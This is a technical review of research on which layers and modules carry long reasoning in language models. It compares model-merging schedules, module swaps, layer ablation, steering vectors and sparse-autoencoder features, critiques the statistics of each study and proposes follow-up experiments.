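The schedule guided by outliers scores 1.3 points higher than uniform. One of the six benchmarks is AIME 2024, where each of the 30 problems is worth about 0.6 points of the overall average, so two problems solved by chance could account for most of the gain. Steadily rising and steadily falling weights both score 6 to 8 points lower than uniform, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance. A random schedule scores only slightly lower than uniform.

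The poor result for rising weights may be compatible with the importance of the last two-thirds in Qwen3-4B, because a schedule that rises with depth takes weight away from the early layers. In Wu and colleagues' results, restoring the first third to Instruct lowered the full mixture's score by 11 points. Zhu and colleagues do not say how steep their slopes were. An 8-point loss would be surprising with a shallow slope, but a steep one would nearly remove the reasoning model from one end of the network.

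They also tested directly whether the high-outlier layers are necessary, by lowering the mixing weight only in layers with many outliers and then only in layers with few. Accuracy fell much faster in the first case, by as much as 40%. This supports the idea that the high-outlier layers matter in a merge, but it doesn't show that they matter specifically for long reasoning, because damage to the first or last layers could harm almost anything the model does.

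The complete ORCA method also shrinks the reasoning model's weights where they are unusually large and adjusts the mixing weights for each prompt. The best version scored 57.4% with 1,696 tokens, compared with 58.3% and 3,817 tokens for the reasoning model and 52.6% and 2,167 tokens for a plain average of the two models. The gain over the plain average is much larger than the gain from the layer schedule, so the schedule alone cannot account for it.

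### Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging, a schedule from curvature

*Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* uses curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move. The sensitivity index for layer *l* is

S_l = tr(H_l) · ‖θ_reasoning,l − θ_base,l‖²

H_l is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to that layer's weights, and its trace, tr(H_l), adds up the curvature along every weight. The matrix is too large to store, so the method estimates the trace by multiplying the matrix by random vectors of +1s and −1s, which can be done without storing the full matrix. Sixteen vectors keep the error below 2%. The second factor is the squared distance between the two models' weights in that layer, so the index is high where the loss is sensitive to the weights and the weights differ a lot between the models.

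The index peaks near the beginning and end of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, much like ORCA's outliers. The method gives those layers a larger share of the reasoning model.

The derivation doesn't fully support that choice. It starts from the base model and estimates how much the loss would rise if a layer received the whole change toward the reasoning model, which implies that sensitive layers should get less of the change. The rule would make more sense if the derivation started from the reasoning model, because the index would then estimate the harm from pulling a layer back toward the base.

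The average mixing weight also drifts. If S̃ is the index rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the average over all layers is

λ̄ + α · (average of S̃ − 1)

where λ̄ is the target and α is 0.15. With peaks only at the two ends, most layers have low scores. If the average score were 0.3, a target of 0.5 would produce an actual average of 0.395. The schedule is therefore milder than its target, which could shorten responses even if it put the weight in the wrong layers.

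On six mathematics benchmarks, the best merge of a 1.5-billion-weight pair scored 48.8% with 2,126 tokens, compared with 47.3% and 5,276 tokens for the reasoning model, a 59.7% reduction in length. The abstract reports a reduction of up to 93.1%, which would leave about 364 tokens. That is only a third of the 1,088 tokens that the base model, the more concise of the pair, averages in the same results. The paper attributes the 93.1% figure to a run with a target weight of 0.3 but gives no row of scores for it, so 59.7% is the safer figure.

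Other numbers in the paper are also inconsistent. It claims an advantage of 4.2 points over ACM-TIES, another merging method. Its table gives ACM-TIES an average of 43.6%, which would make the advantage 5.2 points, but the six individual scores for ACM-TIES average 44.8%, which would make it 4.0. For the 7-billion-weight pair, the "six-benchmark" averages match the averages of only the three benchmarks shown. These errors are a reason to wait for a replication before relying on the curvature map, though they do not prove it wrong.

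### QA-Merging, a selection from hidden-state distance

*QA-Merging* selects the 30% of layers where the two models represent the same problem most differently. In the 1.5-billion-weight pair, these are the eight layers described earlier, where the distance between the models' representations is only 1.3 times that in the other layers.

For each of 128 calibration questions, the method records which model is more accurate, or which gives the shorter response if they are equally accurate. In the selected layers, each weight mixes the two models in its own adjustable proportions, and training pulls the merged model's hidden states toward those of the preferred model. In the other layers, the method averages the two models and then applies a fixed linear correction to the output.

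For the Qwen3-4B pair, the merged model averages 76.4% over seven benchmarks with 5,959 tokens. The Thinking model scores 79.3% with 11,566, and a uniform mixture of the pair at λ = 0.5 scores 73.5% with 6,222. The merged model therefore beats the uniform mixture by 2.9 points with slightly fewer tokens. A uniform mixture at λ = 0.6 would have been a harder test, because in Wu and colleagues' sweep, raising λ from 0.5 to 0.6 added 8.5 points on AIME'25 with only 13% more tokens.

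The evidence for choosing these particular layers comes from the smaller pair.

| Version | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.2 | 76.3 | 26.7 | 62.7 | 2,167 |
| Without layer selection | 85.1 | 74.2 | 16.7 | 58.7 | 2,379 |
| Without calibration | 84.1 | 73.3 | 10.0 | 55.8 | 2,235 |
| Without hidden-state correction | 84.5 | 75.1 | 20.0 | 59.9 | 2,365 |

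Removing layer selection lowers accuracy by 4 points on average. Most of the loss comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy drops by 10 points, or three problems. The calibration questions came from the same three benchmarks, and AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the merge may have been tuned on some of the test problems.

A second test varies how many layers the method calibrates. Accuracy rises quickly up to eight layers and then improves only marginally. If "without layer selection" means calibrating every layer, that version's 10-point loss on AIME 2024 is hard to explain, because calibrating more than eight layers does no harm in the second test. Neither test calibrates eight random layers or the eight with the smallest distances, so the gain might come from calibrating any eight layers, with the hidden-state distance contributing little.

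### Why the maps of depth disagree

Taken together, these methods single out almost every part of the network.

| Source | What it measures or rewards | Layers it singles out |
|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Behavior after mixing a range | Middle and last thirds for the tag, all thirds for accuracy |
| So and colleagues | Correct and short answers | Early layers stay near Thinking, middle feed-forward networks move toward Instruct |
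| Zhu and colleagues | Share of unusually large activations | Both ends |
| *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* | Curvature times squared weight change | Both ends |
| *QA-Merging* | Distance between hidden states | Middle-to-late layers |

Some of the disagreement could come from the models, since the first two maps describe the Qwen3-4B siblings and the other three describe DeepSeek reasoning models built on Qwen2.5, paired with a base model. But the maps probably disagree mainly because they show different things.

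ORCA's map comes from the reasoning model alone. The U shape could be a general feature of the network rather than a result of reasoning training if the same layers also have many outliers in the base model. Plotting the same curve for the base model, or the difference between the two curves, would help show which is true. The curvature map has a similar weakness because the method estimates curvature on random tokens, which contain no reasoning. Only the distance between the weights connects that map to what the reasoning model learned.

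Hidden-state distance compares the two models, but a difference that arises in one layer carries over to later layers. A map of these distances therefore shows where the difference has become visible, which may be well after the layers that caused it.

The mixing weights GRIP chooses for each layer depend on its reward, which favors short, correct answers. Suppose a middle layer makes the model check its work five times, and the first check catches nearly all the errors. The layer is important for long reasoning, but GRIP's reward favors turning it down until only the useful check remains. Its low share of Thinking would then be a sign that it drives length. Another layer might get a low share because it does nothing useful, and the mixing weight alone isn't enough to tell these cases apart. So the drop in Thinking's share in GRIP's middle layers doesn't contradict the range results, in which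 the middle third added more accuracy than either other third when mixed alone.

In GRIP's early layers, a mixing weight that stays near 0.8 is ambiguous. The model may need that layer, or the layer may affect the reward so little that training barely moves its weight. The layer's benefit to accuracy may also happen to offset the drawback of longer output. The early attention weights rose to between 0.85 and 0.9, which is weak evidence that a larger share of the Thinking model there improved the reward. The early feed-forward weights drifted slightly down, which is harder to interpret.

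In Wu and colleagues' tests of layer ranges, the loss from restoring the first third of the layers to Instruct shows that those layers matter at λ = 0.8. But that change lowered their λ all the way to 0, while GRIP's training may have explored only values close to where it started.

Repeating GRIP with every weight starting at 0.5 would give a more direct answer. The weights of layers that matter should move toward Thinking, and the rest should stay near 0.5. Several runs with different random seeds would also show which of the large differences between neighboring layers are repeatable, since two runs could reach the same reward with quite different schedules.

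## Separating attention from feed-forward networks within the layers

A layer's attention part and feed-forward network have separate weights. If mixing layers 12 to 35 makes a hybrid reason at length, the cause could be the 24 feed-forward networks, the 24 attention parts or a combination of the two. An experimenter can separate their effects by giving each layer two mixing weights, one for each part.

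### Leaving one part out of the mix

Wu and colleagues tested the Qwen3-4B pair by leaving either attention or the feed-forward networks out of the full mixture at λ = 0.8 in all 36 layers. Leaving out the feed-forward networks cut the think ratio on AIME'25 from 99.95% to 0.68%, or about 13 of 1,920 responses. Leaving out attention barely changed the think ratio, which was 99.90%, but lowered average accuracy from 80.47% to 71.46%.

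With only two parts, leaving out one is the same as mixing only the other, so each run tests whether one part is sufficient and whether the other is necessary. In this mixture, the feed-forward networks were both necessary and sufficient for the closing tag. Mixing them alone also raised the Instruct model's accuracy by 24.9 points, nearly three quarters of the full mixture's gain, and adding attention contributed the remaining 9.0 points.

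These runs also reduce an earlier doubt about the weights outside the layers. Wu and colleagues describe leaving only the attention or feed-forward weights out of the interpolation, so they probably still interpolated the tied matrix, which scores the closing tag. If so, interpolating both that matrix and all the attention weights was not enough to produce the tag.

However, the feed-forward networks hold 74% of the weights in the layers. By Qwen3-4B's published dimensions, each has about 75 million weights, compared with about 26 million for each attention part. Mixing only the feed-forward networks at λ = 0.8 therefore gives an average λ of 0.59 over all the weights in the layers, and mixing only attention gives 0.21. The uniform mixtures closest to these averages behave much like the corresponding partial mixtures.

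| Mixture | Average λ over the layers' weights | Accuracy (%) | Think ratio (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward networks only, at 0.8 | 0.59 | 71.5 | 99.9 |
| Uniform, at 0.6 | 0.60 | 71.0 | 100.0 |
| Attention only, at 0.8 | 0.21 | – | 0.7 |
| Uniform, at 0.2 | 0.20 | 52.2 | 0.0 |

The feed-forward networks may therefore matter so much simply because they contain most of the weights. The ablation cannot rule this out.

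### Sweeping each part separately

Before training GRIP, So and colleagues moved λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, first in attention only, then in the feed-forward networks only, and then everywhere. They kept λ at 0.5 in whatever they were not varying. They measured average accuracy and length over the same five benchmarks as for GRIP.

| Part varied | Accuracy (%) | Increase in length |
|---|---|---|
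| Attention | between 69.0 and 72.2 | 26% |
| Feed-forward networks | from 61.2 to 78.2 | 178% |

So and colleagues describe attention as "largely inert". Size explains part of the contrast with the feed-forward networks, but probably not all of it. The feed-forward networks have nearly three times as many weights as attention, but interpolating them changed accuracy more than five times as much and length nearly seven times as much.

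The small effect of attention is compatible with Wu and colleagues' 9-point loss, because that loss was on AIME'25 alone, and a 9-point change on one of five benchmarks moves the average by 1.8 points. Attention may also matter more when the feed-forward networks are at 0.8 than when they are at 0.5.

The highest accuracy in the feed-forward sweep was 78.2%, with the feed-forward networks set to 0.9 and attention to 0.5. The trained GRIP schedule reached 76.5%, although its training also rewarded short answers. The best uniform mixture reached 76.0%, only 2.2 points below the sweep's best result. If the models answered each AIME'25 problem once, as seems likely from the scores, getting three more of those problems right would raise the average by 2 points.

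So and colleagues also report that the feed-forward sweep beat the uniform one at every λ from 0.4 up. But both sweeps produce the same model at λ = 0.5, so any gap there must be noise.

GRIP scored 76.5% with separate weights for attention and feed-forward networks, and 73.5% with one weight per layer. The GRIP paper credits the separate weights for this lead, but the version with one weight per layer had trained for less than a third as many steps, so the sweeps are better evidence that separate weights are useful.

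### The case for the attention output projection

Shao and Wu (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*. They attribute reasoning mainly to the output projection, one of the four matrices in attention. The query and key matrices determine which earlier positions are relevant, the value matrix determines what information to take from them, and the output projection turns the result into the vector that attention adds to the residual stream.

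They first looked for clues in how much the weights had changed between the original Qwen models and the reasoning models DeepSeek made by training them on a larger model's reasoning. In the 14B and 32B models, the output projection had changed at least twice as much as any other matrix type. Because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect, they also swapped modules, replacing the chosen matrices in every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with those from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

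| Weights taken from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 accuracy (%) | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7 | 2,421 |
| Output projections | 20.0 | 5,418 |
| Query, key and value matrices | 0.0 | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward networks | 0.0 | 15,532 |
| All | 23.3 | 11,892 |

Replacing only the output projections closed most of the accuracy gap and more than doubled the length of the responses. Replacing the feed-forward networks produced loops such as "walking speeds increase walking speeds faster", which made that hybrid's responses even longer than the reasoning model's.

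At 7B, swapping the output projections still lengthened the responses and did no harm, but it no longer notably improved accuracy on difficult mathematics.

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, give some evidence that the output projection matters for reasoning in a larger model. They swapped output projections between Llama-3.1-8B and its DeepSeek-distilled sibling and tested the hybrids on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Replacing one layer's output projection in the distilled model with the original Llama version lowered accuracy by up to 6 points in the early and middle layers, but changed little in the later ones. When they replaced layers cumulatively, accuracy fell by as much as 40 points within the first few. It is unclear whether the cumulative test replaced only the output projections or whole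 layers, because their description refers to both.

Other evidence makes it hard to single out one matrix. *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) describes removing selected components from the weight matrices of Llama-3.1-8B. The average damage to reasoning scores was 19.5 for the query and key matrices, 15.3 for the feed-forward networks, and 11.6 for the value matrices and output projections. The amounts removed differed across these groups, so the order is uncertain, but all three figures are far above the 2.0 from comparable random removals.

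### Training only some of the weights

After the 7B swap failed, Shao and Wu fine-tuned only some of the weights in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, using 1,000 worked reasoning examples. In every version, they trained the normalization weights, the embedding table and the output head.

| Model | Weights trained in the layers, besides normalization | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | GPQA-Diamond (%) |
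|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | Original model, untrained | 13.3 | 81.0 | 44.9 |
| 14B | None | 13.3 | 72.2 | 41.4 |
| 14B | Output projections | 26.6 | 84.8 | 48.5 |
| 14B | All attention matrices | 23.3 | 85.4 | 49.0 |
| 14B | Everything | 26.6 | 87.2 | 53.0 |
| 32B | Original model, untrained | 16.7 | 83.6 | 48.5 |
| 32B | None | 20.0 | 75.6 | 44.4 |
| 32B | Output projections | 36.7 | 89.0 | 52.0 |
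| 32B | All attention matrices | 30.0 | 88.6 | 52.5 |
| 32B | Everything | 36.7 | 90.6 | 59.1 |

Training only the output projections matched full training on AIME 2024 at both model sizes. In the 32B model, it changed 3.2 billion weights instead of 32.8 billion and ran more than three times as fast. Full training did better on the other two benchmarks, with a lead of 7.1 points on GPQA-Diamond for the 32B model. These results make it hard to accept Shao and Wu's suggestion that the fully trained model was probably memorizing its examples.

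These results show that output projections can learn to improve reasoning, but not that reasoning normally resides there, because training can only put the improvement in the weights it changes. Shao and Wu did not include a version that trained only the feed-forward networks and the same outer weights, which might have done just as well.

The evaluation also forced longer reasoning by blocking the token that ends the thinking section and adding the word "Wait". The scores therefore measure how well each model used extra thinking, and provide little evidence about which weights make a model start or prolong it.

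### Why the swaps and the mixtures disagree

One reason to be cautious about the AIME 2024 gain from 6.7% to 20.0% is that it is a rise from only two problems solved to six. Even if the hybrid kept both of the original successes and added four, all four changes would go in the same direction one time in eight if gains and losses were equally likely. Scores also vary between evaluations of the same model. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* reports 30.0% on AIME for this 1.5B reasoning model, two problems more than Shao and Wu's 23.3%. But noise in the scores can't explain why swapping the feed-forward networks produced nonsense.

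The damage may come from replacing the feed-forward networks completely while leaving attention untouched. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* partially merged both the attention and feed-forward networks in each layer of the same 1.5B pair. A plain average scored 16.7% on AIME, and the other merges scored between 16.7% and 26.7%, so the reasoning model's feed-forward networks can contribute to a working hybrid. However, these merges differed from the complete feed-forward replacement in two ways, because they used milder mixing and also included attention.

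Complete replacement did not cause such damage in the Qwen3-4B pair. At the top end of So and colleagues' feed-forward sweep, the feed-forward networks came entirely from the Thinking model, with attention at 0.5. They report that this merged model was more accurate than the pure Thinking model. This suggests that the distance between the two models matters, since the Qwen3-4B siblings are much closer to each other than to their base, and Shao and Wu's host was a base model. A direct test would completely replace the feed-forward networks in both pairs and leave all of attention at the host's values.

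Feed-forward networks are also easier to break. When Shao and Wu set any one of the three feed-forward matrices to zero in layers 5 to 30 of Qwen2.5-32B, the output became nonsense. When they did the same to the output projections, the model could still hold a sensible conversation. They tested this on very few conversations, but the result illustrates a problem with complete swaps. A module that carries much of the reasoning may look useless because replacing it disrupts everything else, while a smaller module may look important because the model survives its replacement.

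Shao and Wu attribute the 7B failure to mismatched normalization. A normalization step multiplies each entry of the vector by a learned scale before it reaches the next matrix, so the scale and the matrix have to match. Suppose one model scales an entry by 2 and its matrix then multiplies it by 3, while another model scales it by 1 and multiplies it by 6. Both multiply the entry by 6 overall, but combining the first model's scale with the second model's matrix gives 2 × 6 = 12. A mix of 80% of the second matrix and 20% of the first still gives 2 × 5.4 = 10.8, so milder mixing hardly helps.

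The 7B hybrid still failed to reason well when the normalization weights were moved along with the output projections. But this move created new mismatches, because the host's other matrices now received vectors scaled for the reasoning model. A cleaner test would move each set of normalization weights only with the matrices that read from it. Until someone tries that, the mismatch is a plausible explanation without direct support.

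The two kinds of reasoning model may also differ. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) reports that after distillation, all previously active feed-forward networks stayed active, while many new attention heads (separate units within attention) became active. That fits a larger role for attention in distilled models, although a feed-forward network can stay active and still compute something different. For the Qwen3-4B pair, at least, Wu and colleagues' ablation counts against the strong form of Shao and Wu's hypothesis, that the output projection dominates reasoning. The hybrid with none of the Thinking model's attention weights still wrote the tag almost every time and kept most of the accuracy gain.

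### Steps and knowledge

Wu and colleagues interpret their ablation as showing that feed-forward networks "teach the model how to think in steps" and attention provides the knowledge needed to think correctly. A count of closing tags is not enough to support the claim about feed-forward networks. The claim about attention rests on the 9-point drop in accuracy, which could have many causes besides missing knowledge.

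A common view of transformers is closer to the reverse. *Amplify Adjacent Token Differences* (2025) describes the feed-forward network as a kind of memory, where the first matrix determines how strongly to retrieve each stored item and the last matrix contains the items. Attention moves information between positions. On that view, a hybrid without the Thinking model's attention might contain just as much knowledge but be worse at finding an intermediate result from 5,000 tokens earlier. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found attention heads in distilled DeepSeek models that follow the reasoning step by step as the model writes its answer, which would fit this explanation.

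It is also unclear why the Thinking model's attention would contain much extra knowledge, since the sibling models share their pretraining. A better test would sort the wrong answers by type. More misremembered theorems would support Wu and colleagues' reading, while more miscopied numbers or dropped conditions would support the retrieval explanation. Closed-book factual questions that need no long reasoning would also help distinguish the two.

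Du and colleagues already use this idea without such a test. They name "feed-forward network traits" as an example of what their mixture keeps from the Thinking model's reasoning, but they used the same mixing ratio for attention and feed-forward networks.

### Crossing layer ranges with the two parts

The missing experiment would vary depth and module type together. Dividing the layers into thirds, and each third into attention and feed-forward parts, gives six blocks. Each block can be mixed or left at Instruct, which makes 2⁶ = 64 combinations. Wu and colleagues have run nine of these, counting the pure Instruct model and the full mixture. Running all 64 would take about 2.2 billion tokens at 64 answers per AIME'25 problem, but four runs using about 135 million tokens would be enough to answer the most pressing questions.

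| Feed-forward layers mixed | Attention layers mixed | What the run tests |
|---|---|---|
| 12–35 | None | Whether the upper feed-forward networks alone produce the tag |
| 24–35 | None | Whether they account for the 31.20% think ratio of the last third |
| 12–35 | 0–35 | How much accuracy the first third's attention adds |
| 0–35 | 12–35 | How much accuracy the first third's feed-forward networks add |

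The last two runs would divide the 11.0 points that the first third adds when the other two thirds are mixed. Attention may account for much of that gain. GRIP's early attention weights stayed closest to the Thinking model, and Song and colleagues found that output projections mattered most in the early and middle layers. If the third run scored 78% and the fourth 72%, for example, attention would add 8.5 points and the feed-forward networks 2.5, with no interaction between them.

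The experiment needs a control for the difference in size between attention and the feed-forward networks. A uniform mixture at λ = 0.4 almost never writes the tag. From there, raising only attention to λ = 1 brings the average λ over the layers' weights to 0.56, and raising only the feed-forward networks to λ = 0.61 gives the same average. A uniform mixture at λ = 0.56 would probably write the tag in most responses. If the feed-forward version also does so and the attention version does not, the kind of module matters and not just the number of weights.

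Le, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Reasoning in LLM-Based Recommender Systems via Model Merging*, ran a small part of such an experiment outside mathematics. They merged a model that reasons before predicting a user's rating with one that predicts it directly. They then tried leaving the feed-forward networks of six consecutive layers at a time at the reasoning model's values, and found that the last six, layers 30 to 35, were the best ones to leave. However, their reasoning model writes only about 300 tokens in a fixed format, and they suspect that these layers affect how it turns its reasoning into a rating.

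*Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which studies how cues in a prompt bias a model's answers, is a useful example for designing the controls. Its experiment swapped attention patterns, the relevance weights that attention computes, between two checkpoints in chosen layers. Putting a checkpoint's own patterns back reproduced its output scores to four decimal places, which confirmed that the swapping code worked. Other sets of layers served as controls, and the rule for how specific the effect had to be was set in advance. In one of the two model families, the first round of controls failed that rule because two random sets that included layer 17 transferred the behavior about as well as the chosen layers, which showed that the effect was less specific to the chosen layers than it would otherwise have seemed.

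## Checking the answer with layer removal, steering and feature analysis

Besides interpolation, researchers can also look for the layers behind long reasoning by deleting layers, steering the residual stream in chosen directions or splitting it into interpretable features. Several studies that used these methods point to the middle or later layers, as the Qwen3-4B results do. But most of them measure something other than whether a model reasons at length, so the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

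### Removing one layer at a time

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and feed-forward weights of one layer to zero, measured the model's accuracy, and repeated this for every layer. A zeroed layer adds nothing to the residual stream, so the next layer receives the earlier layers' output unchanged. They tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in four versions: the pretrained base, an instruction-tuned model, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and a model trained with reinforcement learning.

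Mathematics depended heavily on a few layers. Removing layer 23 from the Qwen models, or layer 15 or 18 from the Llama models, cut accuracy by 60% to 80%. The pattern was largely the same in all four versions and at every level of difficulty. No layer was critical on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the largest drops were 10% to 30%. Nepal and colleagues conclude that pretraining establishes which layers mathematics depends on, and that post-training largely preserves this pattern.

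In one example, removing layer 23 from the Qwen base model causes arithmetic errors but leaves its step-by-step reasoning in place. The question asks how many hours Joy needs to read 120 pages if she reads 8 pages in 20 minutes. The model still works through numbered steps in fluent English and correctly finds that she reads 0.4 pages per minute. It then calculates 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, and converts 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40.

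This is a single example, but it illustrates why removal and interpolation can give different answers. Suppose a layer does arithmetic equally well in the Instruct and Thinking models. Removing it would ruin both models, but replacing one model's version with the other's would change little. Removal identifies the layers needed for mathematics, whereas interpolation identifies those where post-training made a difference. Nepal and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results don't show whether removing a layer makes a model stop deliberating.

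The critical layers are near the top of a 28-layer Qwen model (layer 23) but near the middle of a 32-layer Llama model (layers 15 and 18). The same relative depths in Qwen3-4B would be about layer 30 for the Qwen result and layers 17 and 20 for the Llama result. In the instruction-tuned Qwen model, attention and the feed-forward network both contribute to the damage at layer 23, but at Llama's layer 18 the feed-forward network accounts for almost all of it.

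Song and colleagues removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B and from Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off, and found that removing middle or deep layers sharply reduced accuracy on GSM8K. Models trained on chains of thought withstood removal better, so post-training may change how much removing a layer hurts accuracy, even if the same layers remain important.

*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) applied the same kind of test to models that handle images as well as text. On text-only mathematics, these models depended mostly on their late layers and relatively little on their early ones.

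Early layers mattered much more in *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*. This 2026 paper divided Falcon-H1, which combines attention with state-space modules, into thirds. Removing attention from the middle third lowered GSM8K accuracy from 40% to zero, and removing the state-space modules from the early third lowered it to 2%. Both thirds were essential, at least when they lost all their modules of one type at once.

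### Removing a layer and restoring it

In an informal 2026 experiment that comes closer to the central pair, researchers zeroed individual layers in a Qwen3-4B Thinking model and tested it on GSM8K, where the intact model scores about 95%. Accuracy fell to 6.25% without layer 6 and to zero without layer 23 or layer 26. These scores suggest that the test used only 16 problems, but drops this large are unlikely to be noise. The match with layer 23 in Nepal and colleagues' results is a coincidence, because that layer is much closer to the top of their 28-layer model than of this 36-layer one.

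The model clearly needs layer 6, but that layer did not have to change for the model to start thinking. Wu and colleagues' range [12, 35] leaves layer 6 with its Instruct weights, and the hybrid still writes the closing tag every time and keeps most of the accuracy gain. The Instruct model's layer 6 can evidently do most of what the Thinking model's layer 6 does.

The Thinking model's weights had moved furthest from the pretrained base in layers 14 to 23, but only one of the three critical layers, layer 23, is in that range.

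An experimenter could run two tests on every layer of the Thinking model. Setting the layer to zero would test whether the layer is necessary, and replacing it with the Instruct model's version would test whether the difference between the two versions matters.

| Harm from zeroing | Harm from restoring to Instruct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Small | Both siblings need the layer, and it does much the same job in each |
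| Large | Large | The model needs the layer, and post-training changed what it does |
| Small | Large | The Instruct version disrupts the Thinking model's other layers |
| Small | Small | Little depends on this layer alone |

Generating 8 answers to each AIME'25 problem in all 72 settings would take about 394 million tokens at the Thinking model's average length. Recording the think ratio and length as well as accuracy would show whether any layer matters for deliberation but not for accuracy.

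### Transplanting a critical layer

If a critical layer contained reasoning in a portable form, moving it to another model should help that model reason. The same researchers tried this with SDAR, a diffusion language model that writes text in blocks and refines each block over several passes. SDAR started from the pretrained Qwen3 weights, so its layers have the same shape as those of the Qwen3 Thinking model. Layer 6 looked promising because zeroing it also reduced SDAR's accuracy to 6.25%. The two models' activations also diverged most abruptly at that layer, where their similarity score fell from 0.89 to 0.07.

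The researchers briefly trained SDAR to write thinking tags, then either mixed the Thinking model's layer 6 into SDAR's or replaced SDAR's layer completely. In early tests on 16 problems, accuracy was as high as 100%. On all 1,319 GSM8K test problems, however, the complete replacement scored between 58% and 80%, and a mix with 30% of the Thinking model's layer scored 79%. SDAR with its original layer scored 86% to 89%.

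The early success is unsurprising because the test was so small. A model that solves 88% of problems will solve all of a random 16 about 13% of the time, and the researchers tried several mixtures, which gave them more chances of a perfect score.

The failed transplant is a good reason not to assume that a critical layer contains the reasoning. It is weaker evidence about layer ranges in the Qwen3-4B pair, because it moved one layer instead of a block and SDAR generates text differently.

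A mix with only 10% of the Thinking model in layer 6 scored 61% to 80%, while a mix with 10% in every layer scored 87%. It is hard to explain by the transplanted weights alone why the smaller change did more harm, so some of the loss may also have another cause.

The researchers attribute the failure to the geometry of the weight changes. They compared the changes from reasoning training in the two models and found a cosine similarity of 0.001, so the changes are almost exactly perpendicular. But any two unrelated changes to billions of weights are likely to be nearly perpendicular. The measurement shows that the two kinds of training had little in common, without showing that this caused the failure.

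### Steering the residual stream

Steering means adding a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs and recording how the output changes. The model's weights stay the same. A common way to find the vector is to average the model's activations in two situations and subtract one average from the other.

In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) used steering to study whether a model relies on the steps it writes. They first altered the numbers in a step and measured how much the probability of the model's original answer changed, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those steps altered too. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. If altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.80 in one case and from 0.50 to 0.20 in the other, its score is (0.10 + 0.30)/2 = 0.20. They call a step decorative if its score is close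 to zero.

At each layer *l*, the steering direction is the difference between the average activations for high-scoring and low-scoring steps:

v_l = mean(h_l, high-scoring steps) − mean(h_l, low-scoring steps)

The test of this direction used problems where the model had ignored an error in one step and still answered correctly. Adding the direction to that step should make the model use the faulty step and get the problem wrong. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, this happened in 49.8% of cases on a standard mathematics set, compared with 2.0% for a random vector of the same length.

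They also subtracted the direction from steps whose errors had misled the model. This corrected 69.2% of the answers, but subtracting a random vector corrected 30.2%, so part of the effect comes from disturbing the step at all. All these figures are for whichever layer worked best.

The strongest layers were 15 to 22 out of 28 on all three sets of problems. In Qwen3-4B, these correspond to about layers 19 to 29, which would cross the boundary between the middle and last thirds. This may not explain the interaction between those thirds in Wu and colleagues' results, because Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model uses a step that is already there, and a model can write thousands of tokens of reasoning without using most of them.

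Steering may also work better in the middle of a network for causes unrelated to reasoning. Later layers can overwrite a vector added very early, and a vector added very late has few layers left to act on it.

A steering vector that makes a model reason at length would be more relevant. Zhao and colleagues cite several studies that lengthened or shortened chains of thought this way. If such a vector works at layer 12 of an Instruct model, that model's own upper layers must be able to produce long reasoning. The Thinking model's weights in layers 12 to 35 would then be sufficient for long reasoning, as the range results indicate, but not necessary.

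*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) tries to reproduce the difference between a base model and a thinking model by adding vectors for particular reasoning behaviors while the base model writes. It reports that the share of the thinking model's performance recovered this way differs greatly between models trained with reinforcement learning and models distilled from another model's reasoning. If the two kinds of training teach different things, layer results from distilled DeepSeek models may not carry over to the Qwen3-4B pair.

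Researchers can also train steering vectors directly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) does this with reinforcement learning, then traces how the vectors act on later parts of the network. According to the paper, steering vectors are widely viewed as amplifying computations that a model already performs.

*Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trains one vector for each layer from 5 to 20 by default. In a model as wide as Qwen3-4B, that is 16 · 2,560 = 40,960 trainable numbers, about a hundred-thousandth of the model's weights. The researchers chose the range in advance, so good results would not show that these layers are better than others.

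They also train a single selected layer at a time, which would suit the Qwen3-4B pair well. An experimenter could train one vector at each layer of the Instruct model to imitate the Thinking model's responses, then compare length, accuracy and think ratio across all 36 layers. The results would show at which layers adding a vector is enough to start long reasoning, but not which layers need the Thinking model's weights.

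### Features that appear when a model thinks

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. If **h** is the residual-stream vector, the autoencoder approximates it as

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

where the d's are the dictionary directions, called features, *b* is a fixed offset, and most of the z's are zero. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something a person can recognize, such as a logical connective or a moment of doubt.

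In *The Tell-Tale Norm*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a separate autoencoder for every layer of several models, mainly from the Qwen3 family. They had each model answer the same questions with and without a chain of thought, and selected the features whose average activation rose most in the thinking responses. In every Qwen3 model, the five strongest features peaked in the last quarter of the layers, which would be layers 27 to 35 in a 36-layer model.

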